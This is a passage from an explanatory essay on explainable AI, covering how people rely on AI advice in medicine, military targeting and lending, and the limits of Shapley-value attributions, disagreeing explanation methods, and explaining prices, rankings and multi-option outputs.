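*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports a much smaller study in which ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, first without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with explanations as well. Predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change could be due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with explanations. As in the pooled experiments with lay participants, most of the improvement came from the AI's recommendations.

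Clinicians' trust is a poor substitute for these measurements. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging and found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who agreed with an AI's diagnosis trusted it very slightly more when its explanation overlapped with their own. But the explanations can also overlap when both the clinician and the AI are wrong.

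### The same explanation can help and harm

Xu and colleagues also ran their experiment with 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma from ordinary moles. Participants started at about 70 per cent accuracy, so wrong advice could noticeably lower their scores. The AI was right on ten of the twelve images each person saw.

| Change in accuracy after advice, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
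|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction with written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written rationale made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They did 4.8 points better when the AI was right and 6.5 points worse when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the net gain was about 3 points. As in the 100-case example, a less accurate AI would remove this benefit. If people reacted in the same way, the gain would disappear with an AI that was right in about 58 per cent of cases, since 0.58 × 4.8 is roughly equal to 0.42 × 6.5.

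So the value of a persuasive explanation depends on which error its users are already making. It can correct underreliance among clinicians who dismiss a good system, as the annotations on brain scans seem to have done. When people already accept nearly everything the AI recommends, they reject little good advice, so the explanation mostly makes them less likely to question the AI's mistakes. Before buying an explanation tool, a hospital could find out which situation it is in by checking how often its staff override right and wrong recommendations.

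An explanation that lets people check the answer could reduce both errors at once, but the clinical trials contain little clear evidence of this.

### Soldiers and targets

Armed forces now use AI systems that recommend targets, and people can die if a soldier wrongly rejects a system's output or wrongly accepts it. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down. Most public concern is about the opposite error, in which a soldier approves a strike because a computer recommended it.

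*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the most direct study of explanations in this setting. The researchers built a realistic copy of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to follow advice because it comes from an algorithm. This aversion was strongest when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explanations reduced it and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

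These results concern what people accepted, and greater acceptance doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, the study measured approval of the strike and certainty about the decision, and compared the AI's recommendations with those of human analysts. Neither the abstract nor this summary mentions a measure of accuracy, or a set of recommendations that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Without one, we can't tell whether the personnel relied on the AI too little. An officer who is averse to algorithms may still be right to refuse a strike that would kill many civilians.

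The explanations may also have worked by supplying evidence. The same reader describes them as three pieces of source data shown with each scenario. These resemble the documents that people could open to check a verdict in the fact-checking experiment, and they could help an officer assess the target itself. But they could also make a weak case look well supported, and approval rates would rise either way. Judging from the summary, the explanations seem to have appeared only in the later experiment, so some of the reduction in aversion could come from other differences between the two experiments.

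Kahn and colleagues did randomize whether the advice was right. In May 2025 they tested how well 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, could tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The cadets saw each plane for 7 or 10 seconds, gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst in most rounds, and could then change their answer. The advice came without an explanation. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

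In the easier rounds, where people could check the plane against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, so cadets were less than half as likely to be misled on either measure. Kahn and colleagues think military training may be the reason, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar, and had scored much better when practising.

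The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of cases, about the same as the public, but this probably greatly overstates their underreliance. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of the rounds, which makes about 524 advised rounds in all, and the percentage is out of 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start. A cadet who identified a plane correctly, saw the AI confirm it and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets had been right in 77 per cent of practice rounds, so such cases could account for most of the reported rejections.

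Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested system would be sensible in the field, but in the experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other, so the result doesn't show that cadets could tell good advice from bad.

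Reports from the war in Gaza seem to conflict with both experiments. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage quoted under Schneier's post, mentions reports that Israeli operators approved suggestions from a targeting system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong. They attribute Israel's use of the system to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept, and cite later *Washington Post* reporting.

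The reports and the experiments could both be right. A study participant can hesitate over a strike without consequences, while an operator works under orders, with a queue of targets and rules set by someone else. Kahn and colleagues note that organisations can instruct personnel, through their procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the error is the organisation's and an individual's scepticism may not matter.

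If officers are rejecting well-founded recommendations, source data that makes them approve more often could prevent mistakes like the one on the Vincennes. If operators are approving targets in 20 seconds, they have little time to examine the data, and seeing it may just make them feel more justified in approving. To tell which is happening, researchers would need to include targets whose true status they know, and give some personnel as little time as operators have in practice.

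## Why many interacting factors resist a short explanation

Even a clinician with plenty of time can use an explanation only if a few numbers or sentences can describe what the model computed. Some models are simple enough for this. Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding 2 points for each £1,000 of income and 3 for each year at the same address, then subtracting 1 for each £1,000 of debt. Anyone who knows those three weights can calculate any applicant's score from these figures, and how much it would change if one of them were wrong.

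This model is additive, meaning its output is a sum of separate effects, one for each factor. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) explains a single output of a linear model like this one by multiplying each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value. Suppose the reference is a typical customer with an income of £25,000, debts of £10,000 and eight years at one address. An applicant with £30,000, £24,000 and ten years gets +10 for income, −14 for debt and +6 for address, which puts him 2 points above the typical customer. A different reference value would give different numbers, a problem that matters most for graded outputs. Some additive models have curved effects. For example, debt might not lower the score until it passes £15,000. The officer then needs a curve for each factor instead of a number, but she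 can still read the curves one at a time.

When factors interact, the effect of one depends on the others. Suppose debt counts against an applicant only if he has also missed a payment. "Debt: −14" may then be right for an applicant who has missed a payment and wrong for one who owes the same amount but has always paid on time. If all the factors are yes-or-no, one factor can have a different effect for every combination of the others, so in a model with 11 factors a single factor could have 1,024 different effects.

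Participants in the study by He and colleagues saw loan applications with 11 factors, which form 55 pairs and 2,048 subsets. A well-known set of German credit records has 20 factors, which form 190 pairs and 1,048,576 subsets. A trained model may depend strongly on only a few of these combinations, but someone has to find out which ones, and a chart with one bar per factor can't show them.

### What a Shapley value averages

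SHAP sets the length of each bar with a Shapley value, a quantity from 1950s game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. As Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, write it, the value for factor i among n factors is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other factors, and |S| is the number of factors in S. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and all the others stay at the reference value, or baseline.

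The factors can switch from their baseline values to the applicant's values one at a time, in any order. The Shapley value of income is the change in the output when income switches, averaged over every possible order. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before income.

Shapley values are popular partly because they are the only way to satisfy four reasonable conditions at once. Letzgus and colleagues list them: the values add up to the output being explained (measured from the baseline), interchangeable factors get equal values, the values for a sum of two models are the sums of their values, and a factor that never changes the output gets zero. The drawback they mention is the amount of computation required. The number of subsets doubles with each new factor, so exact calculation is impractical for most models with more than 15 or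 20 inputs, and software usually estimates the values from a sample.

Even exact Shapley values can hide how factors interact. Take two models, f = x₁ + x₂ and g = 2·x₁·x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. Each factor gets a Shapley value of 1 in both models, even though in g, raising only one factor from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0.

| Factors switched on | Neither | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both |
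|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output of g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In f, switching on x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 1. In g, switching on x₁ adds nothing if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is also 1. The same holds for x₂. Both models output 2, and both charts show two bars of length 1.

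The officer should treat f and g differently, though. Suppose the outputs are risk points, x₁ is a high debt, x₂ is a missed payment, and the bank rejects anyone with at least 1 point. The officer then discovers that the missed payment was a clerical error. Under f the applicant still has 1 point and is still rejected, but under g he drops to 0 and should get the loan. She can't tell from the chart which function the model uses, and she will probably assume f, since two bars side by side look like amounts she can subtract.

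A number for the pair would distinguish the two models. To calculate it, we take the output with both factors on, subtract the two outputs with only one factor on, and add back the output with neither on. This gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for f and 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 for g. Letzgus and colleagues mention a family of "higher-order" methods that look for groups of factors that contribute only when they occur together. But the explanation gets long, because one number per factor and one per pair makes 66 numbers for 11 factors and 210 for 20. Pairs may not be enough either, because in a model like x₁·x₂·x₃ every pair number calculated this way is zero. Showing only the largest interactions works well if the model has a few strong ones, but badly if it has many weak ones that add up.

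Averaging can also give an important factor a score of zero. In one version of an example by Létoffé and colleagues, two yes-or-no factors determine the output. If the first factor is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is 3 when the second is 1 and −5 when it is 0. For a case where both factors are 1, the Shapley values are 0 for the first factor and 1 for the second, where v(S) is the average output over all cases that match this one on the factors in S. Learning that the first factor is 1 raises the expected output by 1 if we don't know the second factor and lowers it by 1 if we do, so the two effects average to 0.

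A reader would conclude that the first factor was irrelevant, although it alone determines the output. Changing only the first factor would move the output from 1 to 3, and changing only the second would do nothing. Létoffé and colleagues prove that there are arbitrarily many yes-or-no classifiers with problems of this kind, and that smooth models with numerical outputs can have them too. Their proofs do not show how often the models that banks and hospitals train have these problems.

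### Factors that carry the same information

Income and tax paid rise together, so a model can use either one with similar results. This makes attribution difficult even when no factors interact. Suppose half of all applicants have a high income and a high tax bill (both 1), the rest have neither (both 0), and the model's output equals the income factor. For a high earner, there are two common ways to fill in a factor that is not yet switched on.

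One way to fill in a switched-off factor is to draw its value from the whole population, regardless of the applicant's other values. Income then gets 0.5 and tax gets 0, which is correct, because the model uses only income. But the software has to run the model on people with a high income and no tax bill, who do not exist, and a more complicated model might produce any output for them. The alternative is to draw only from applicants who match on the factors already switched on. All the cases are then realistic, but the tax bill reveals the income, so each factor gets 0.25, and half the credit goes to tax, which the model never uses. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers that found large attributions for irrelevant factors with this version of SHAP.

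When factors are correlated, an explanation can mislead an auditor about whether a model uses a sensitive one. Afroogh and colleagues cite work in which explanations made a model seem to depend on race when it depended on a less sensitive factor correlated with race, such as age. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied the more worrying case, in which a model uses race but its explanation omits it.

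Suppose a model is permitted to use one factor but forbidden to use another, and the two factors always have the same value. The model can use only the forbidden factor while a summary of it mentions only the permitted one, and the summary and the model will still agree on every case. Researchers often grade such summaries by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the summary and the model give the same output. This summary has 100 per cent fidelity, although it names the wrong factor.

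In their experiment on bail, Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether he would flee or reoffend. The students chose race and gender as the facts to leave out, and earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court as the most relevant. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students considered most relevant, and generated three summaries of it. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

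| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender and the relevant facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with the relevant facts, without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

With only about ten students per group, the percentages are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 80 points. The students also knew that the summaries described correlations, not causes. The researchers deliberately searched for misleading summaries, which an honest bank would not do. Still, the fidelity scores would not have exposed the deception, and ordinary software that picks the summary with the best score could choose a misleading one by accident. Changing only the defendant's race in the file would have been a better check. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other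 students explore how the model treated different groups, and only one trusted it.

### Methods that disagree

Analysts can compute attributions for the same output with different methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who did this in their jobs. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One described a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at the top factors, their order and their signs.

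Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures and applied them to six methods. On a data set with seven factors about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit records, which have 20 factors. On news articles, fewer than a tenth of the top words matched in rank for most pairs of methods. Disagreement for a neural network was also similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, a much simpler model. These results fit the idea that more factors and more complex models make attributions less stable, but a handful of data sets can't establish it. Images did not follow this pattern, as LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90) when both worked with the same large regions of the picture.

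Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the study, two methods that measure how steeply the output responds to each factor agreed well with each other, as did two that measure how much each factor contributed relative to a reference. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly. The additive model from the start of this section shows why. Its output responds most steeply to address (3 points per year), then income (2), then debt (1). The applicant's contributions rank in the opposite order, with debt first (14), then income (10), then address (6). An officer who wants to know what would change the score needs the first ranking, and one who wants to know why this applicant's score is unusual needs the second, but the two kinds of chart look the same.

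Practitioners mostly lack a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed such explanations to another group, about half from universities and half from companies. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. This would spare analysts some confusion, but two methods can agree and still share the same fault.

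### A limit on what attributions can guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably show what would happen to the output if a factor changed, although people often use them for this. The result covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate effects, each factor gets the attribution it would get if its own effect were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

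Even in a model with one factor, an attribution can fail to show how changing that factor would change the output. Suppose a model uses only income, gives an applicant earning £30,000 a score of 0.7, and gives 0.5 on average. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, +0.2. But the score might be rising with income at £30,000, or it might be falling after a peak at £28,000. The attribution is +0.2 either way, so it doesn't show whether a pay rise would help the applicant. Linearity extends the argument to models with many factors, even if the factors don't interact, as long as the output can curve as a factor changes.

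The theorem needs two assumptions. Around the applicant's value the factor must be able to vary continuously, and some of the baseline cases must lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces that bend outside that range, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. Linear models fall outside the theorem, and for them the common methods give the right answer. Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attributions satisfies

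specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model lacks it. Each is calculated for the model where it is lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem rules out a guarantee in the least favourable case, but real training might never produce the models used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a factor would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much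 better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

SHAP describes how a case differs from the average, which is not what the test examined, so a defender could call the test unfair. But people do read SHAP charts as if they showed what the test examined. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

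As a remedy, they suggest changing the inputs and running the model again. For ten factors and a model whose output cannot jump suddenly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of the factors that matter, with no false alarms. A computer can do that quickly for most models. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of factors changed together, so finding interactions this way also takes a lot of computation.

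### How many interacting factors people can follow

Even if software found all of a model's important interactions and described them correctly, the officer would still have to understand them. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how complex an interaction people can understand. Participants looked at bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics and had to choose the wording that described each graph correctly. A description might begin with a preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones, then add that the preference was stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate, and so on through further conditions. The 30 participants were academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience of reading this kind of data.

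People were significantly slower and less accurate with interactions of four variables than with interactions of three, and with five they did no better than chance. The University of Queensland (2005) summarized this as a limit of four variables for most people. The finding comes from one small study with one kind of task, but the participants were better prepared than most users of an AI system would be, and each variable had only two values.

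The limit applies to variables that a person must consider together. Twenty factors in an additive model are tedious, but the officer can take them one by one. People can also avoid the limit by treating a combination of variables as a single variable. For example, debt and income interact in most lenders' judgements, so lenders think about the ratio of the two. This works only when someone has found a combination that makes sense, and there is no reason to expect a neural network to build its output from combinations that have names.

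Afroogh and colleagues call the result a paradox because an explanation that follows the model closely overloads its readers, while one they can understand omits or misstates what the model does. That seems right for models with many strong interactions, but a model with three separate effects poses no paradox because its full explanation fits on one line.

### Apartment prices with two factors or eight

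If complexity were the only obstacle, people should decide better with a simple model whose workings they can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. For some, the model used two factors, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. For others it used eight, adding factors such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of each group could see the model's weights, and the other half could not.

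Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception among the test cases. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the screen presented the model. The two-factor model was short enough to memorise. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

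In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then took a test on twelve. For each test apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Another group worked without a model.

People who could see the two-factor model were clearly the best at guessing their model's predictions, so in that sense they understood it. They were also slightly more confident in it than people with the hidden eight-factor model were in theirs. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely or make better estimates. On ordinary apartments, people with any model did better than people without one, and would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

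The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large mistake. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-factor model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment at about $1.5 million, far too high. People who could see the weights could see the cause of the error, yet they corrected it less than people who couldn't see inside the model.

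| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the rest of the US | Corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Corrected less without the warning, no clear difference with it |

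Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people too much to read, so they overlooked the apartment's odd layout. The later experiments fit this explanation, because people who priced the apartments first had already looked at each one properly, and the warning pointed to what the others had missed. In the first two experiments, people who understood the model may also have stayed close to its inflated price because they had just written it down as their guess. But the harm remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, so this cannot be the full explanation. People who could see all eight weights in the first two experiments also did worst at predicting the model and at estimating ordinary prices, although the researchers only noticed this afterwards.

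The study used one task and one kind of model, and its participants were not estate agents. It also tested readable models, not explanations added to opaque ones. But a linear model with two factors is about as simple as a useful model gets, so complexity cannot explain why seeing it failed to help. The model omitted an interaction, since a third bathroom adds much less value to a one-bedroom apartment than to a large one. To notice that, people had to compare the weights with their own knowledge of apartments, and most did not do this unprompted.

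### When a simple model is enough

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions organisations should stop explaining black-box models and use readable ones instead. She claimed that when the data are a table of meaningful factors, a carefully built simple model is often about as accurate as a complicated one. If she is right, the officer can use a simple model and read it directly, which largely avoids the problems with attributions.

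In the apartment example, the two-factor and eight-factor models were almost equally accurate, so six of the factors added very little. Lending and bail decisions use similar tables, and Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks they trained on such tables had learned fairly simple functions, because simple attribution methods worked better there than on images. The case for a simple model is much weaker for photographs, scans and free text, where a single pixel or word means little alone and the model has to combine many of them to recognise anything. Krishna and colleagues, like Lakkaraju and Bastani, treat the greater accuracy of complex models as the usual reason for needing explanations. A bank can train both kinds of model on its own records and compare them on applicants left out of the training data, without having to settle the question in general.

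A readable model can also include one or two interactions if someone knows which ones to add. A factor for bathrooms per bedroom might have fixed the apartment model without making it much longer. Correlated factors can still make a readable model confusing. The eight-factor model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to offset what it had already counted under bedrooms and bathrooms, which a buyer could easily read as a mistake.

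Readable models seem to help people who have time to study them. The researchers designed their trick apartments by looking at the model's weights and working out where it would go wrong, which they say would have been harder with a black box. A bank's auditors could do the same before the model went into use, then warn officers about the kinds of applicant it handles badly. It is less clear that a readable model helps the officers themselves. On Haag's pooled estimate, adding an explanation to a recommendation produces at most about one more correct decision in 100, and the apartment experiments found no gain from showing people the model. If the readable model is two points less accurate than the opaque one, switching to it will probably make the bank's decisions worse, so the bank would need another reason to switch, such as fairer appeals or easier audits.

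## Why scores, rankings and multiple options are harder to explain than yes or no

Even a model with three factors and no interactions can be awkward to explain if its output is a price. When the bank's model returns "reject", the obvious alternative is "accept", so the loan officer can ask why it didn't return that and what change to the application would have reversed the result. A house valuation of £330,000 has no obvious alternative. A buyer who asks "why £330,000?" might want to know why the house costs more than most in the city, or why it costs more than the one around the corner, and these questions have different answers.

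Letzgus and colleagues point out that most explanation methods were developed for yes-or-no outputs and use the boundary between the two answers as their point of comparison. A price or an energy reading has no such boundary, so they argue that the user should choose a reference value instead. They also argue that the explanation should be in the output's own unit, such as money for a price.

### One price, several correct explanations

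Suppose a model calculates a house's price in thousands of pounds as 3 × area + 20 × rooms − 10 × km, where area is in square metres and km is the distance from the city centre. For a 100 m² house with 4 rooms, 5 km from the centre, the price is 300 + 80 − 50 = 330, or £330,000. As in the bank's additive model, each factor's contribution is its weight times its difference from the reference value.

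| Reference house | Its price | Area | Rooms | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average: 70 m², 3 rooms, 10 km | 170 | +90 | +20 | +50 | +160 |
| Comparable: 105 m², 4 rooms, 8 km | 315 | −15 | 0 | +30 | +15 |
| Another at the same price: 85 m², 4 rooms, 2 km | 315 | +45 | 0 | −30 | +15 |

Area is the main reason for the high price when the house is compared with the average house, but it is a reason for a lower price when the comparison is with the house of 105 m², and the whole premium then comes from being closer to the centre. Both explanations are correct. The first would suit someone wondering whether they can afford this kind of house, and the second would suit someone haggling with the seller. But if a chart shows "area: −15" without stating the comparison used, a reader could easily conclude that the model lowers the price of a house for being large.

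Choosing a reference price isn't enough either, as the last row of the table shows. Two houses can both cost £315,000 for different reasons, and switching the reference from one to the other reverses the signs for area and distance. Letzgus and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest either averaging over many cases that share the reference value, which takes a lot of computation, or altering the neural network to output the difference from that value. For a house buyer, using an actual house as the reference seems simpler.

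The reference also matters when factors interact. In an example from Letzgus and colleagues, two people bid 1,100 and 900 for an item, and the higher bid sets the price. If the price is measured from zero, both bidders get a large share of the credit (Shapley values of 650 and 450). But if the seller would never accept less than 1,000, it is more useful to explain why the price is 100 above that minimum. The higher bidder accounts for all of that 100, because the other bidder would not have bought the item even at the minimum.

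Ordinary methods can explain the answer to a yes-or-no question about the price, such as whether it exceeds 1,000, but the amounts they give may not be right for the price itself. Letzgus and colleagues object that many different functions give the same yes-or-no answer. For example, the price and the price squared divided by 1,000 both cross 1,000 at the same point, but for a bid of 1,100 the first is 100 above it and the second is 210 above it. An explanation of the yes-or-no answer could be based on either function.

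A price is in one respect easier to explain than a yes or no, because each factor's contribution can be given in pounds, which everyone understands, whereas contributions to a loan rejection may be in log-odds. The amounts in pounds are meaningful only if they add up to the difference between the predicted price and the reference price. Software can rescale any set of contributions to add up, but Letzgus and colleagues warn that the rescaled amounts are unlikely to be what each factor really contributed.

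### Comparable houses

Estate agents already explain prices by starting from similar houses and adjusting for the differences. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a method for explaining an AI model's valuations. The method picks comparable houses with known prices, changes one factor at a time until each matches the house being valued, and uses the model to estimate what each change is worth. In one example, a comparable house sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet takes off $76,800, improving its condition by one grade adds $2,800, and moving it slightly closer to downtown adds $44,800, for an adjusted price of about $571,000.

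The move downtown in that example is only 0.05 miles, or about 80 metres. The $44,800 adjustment may accurately reflect what the model learned, but few buyers would believe that 80 metres is worth that much. Step-by-step explanations at least let buyers see such oddities, and a buyer who noticed this one would have good reason to question the valuation.

In interviews with 25 students, those with a background in real estate found the adjustments familiar, while several others found the full table of steps overwhelming. In a later experiment, people estimated values more accurately with the step-by-step adjustments than with any of three simpler versions. But all four versions included comparable houses, so the experiment can't show whether the adjustments are better than a prediction alone.

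### How large a change counts

A counterfactual explanation of a rejected loan only has to describe a change that would have got the loan accepted. When the output is a number, such as a house price, almost any change to the inputs changes it. For example, a model that values a house at £330,000 might value it at £329,000 if it were 100 metres further from the city centre, which is true but useless to know. Someone has to decide how large a change in price is worth explaining, and whether to explain an increase or a decrease.

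The size of the price change chosen as the target affects which factors can appear in the explanation. To lower the price by £50,000, the house would have to be 5 km further out or about 17 m² smaller. Removing rooms alone can't lower it by exactly £50,000, because two fewer rooms take off £40,000 and three take off £60,000. If the target were a £20,000 reduction, removing one room would be enough.

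Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, chose a drop of 50,000 when they generated counterfactuals for house prices. They also tested interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each factor instead of a single value. For the £330,000 house, an interval counterfactual might be that any house of 75 to 83 m² with 4 rooms, 5 to 6 km from the centre, would cost at least £50,000 less. This explanation covers a whole group of houses, but it still depends on the choice of £50,000.

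### Uncertainty and cut-offs

A yes-or-no model usually computes a score or probability before giving its answer, and this can be a rough guide to how certain the answer is. An estimated house price of £330,000 comes with no such guide. Developers can add an interval, such as £290,000 to £370,000, but then both the estimate and the width of the interval need explaining. The reasons may have little in common. Closeness to the centre might raise the price, while an unusual layout might widen the interval because the model learned from few similar houses. A chart of contributions to the price would explain only the estimate.

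An interval can also show that an explanation is more precise than the model. The model values the £330,000 house at £15,000 more than its comparable, but the interval is £80,000 wide. The explanation correctly accounts for the £15,000 difference in the model's output, yet the comparable could easily be the one that is actually worth more. The house-price model that Zhang and colleagues used was off by $107,800 on average, nearly 40 times the $2,800 adjustment for condition in their example.

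Organisations often turn a score into an action by setting a cut-off. Suppose a lender offers a mortgage only on houses that the model values at £320,000 or more. The explanation now has a boundary again. The house passes by £10,000, and would have failed if it were slightly more than 1 km further out. But the interval extends well below £320,000, so the house may be worth less than that. A "pass" doesn't show this uncertainty, or distinguish this house from one valued at £600,000.

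The cut-off also comes from the lender, not the model. If the lender raised it to £340,000, the house would fail, even though its price and every contribution to that price stayed the same. A buyer given only a feature attribution would look for the reason in the house. A proper explanation of the refusal would have to include the cut-off and, ideally, the lender's reason for it.

### Several options

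Suppose an AI recommends one of five possible diagnoses. The doctor may want to know why it ranked pneumonia above heart failure, or bronchitis above influenza, and there are 10 such pairs. With 11 factors and one number per factor, explaining every pair takes 110 numbers, compared with 11 for a yes or no.

She needs only 44 of them to compare the recommended diagnosis with each of the other four. If the software explained each diagnosis separately against a common reference, it would need 55 numbers, and she could work out any comparison by subtraction, though few doctors would have time for that. The shortest explanation uses 11 numbers to compare the top diagnosis with the runner-up, but it doesn't help a doctor who suspected heart failure if the runner-up was influenza.

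Explaining only the top diagnosis also takes 11 numbers, but they can be misleading. Suppose fever adds 2 points to the scores for both pneumonia and influenza, while a blood test adds 0.5 to the pneumonia score and subtracts 1 from the influenza score. On a chart for pneumonia, fever has the longer bar, although it makes no difference to the choice between the two. A doctor checking that choice should look at the blood test, which favours pneumonia by 1.5 points.

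### Rankings

In a ranking, an item's place depends on the other items' scores as well as its own. Suppose the model ranks five houses priced at 420, 330, 325, 250 and 170 (in thousands), and the house from the earlier example comes second. Compared with the average house, its area adds 90 to its price, its distance adds 50 and its rooms add 20. Without the 20 for rooms its price would be 310, and without the 50 for distance it would be 280. Either change would put it third. Without the 90 for area it would be fourth. Rooms and distance therefore matter equally for its rank, although the chart's bar for distance is two and a half times as long as the bar for rooms.

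The price increase needed to move up a place is just as uneven. The third house would overtake the second with an increase of slightly more than £5,000, but the second would need more than £90,000 to reach first. A house can also drop in the ranking without changing, if a more expensive one comes onto the market. If all five houses were 5 km from the centre, distance would contribute to every price but have no effect on the order.

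An explanation of a rank therefore has to include the competitors, and it goes out of date when the list changes. Often only one part of the ranking matters. An employer who will interview three of five applicants mainly needs to know why the third ranked above the fourth. This is again a cut-off, but it depends on who applies, so the fourth applicant may have missed out only because someone stronger applied. Anyone advising that applicant on how to improve next time would then have to guess who else will apply.

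### Measuring how far people follow a number

Graded outputs also need a different measure of reliance. Someone who disagrees with an AI on a yes-or-no question either switches or doesn't, but someone who disagrees about a price can move part of the way. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate).

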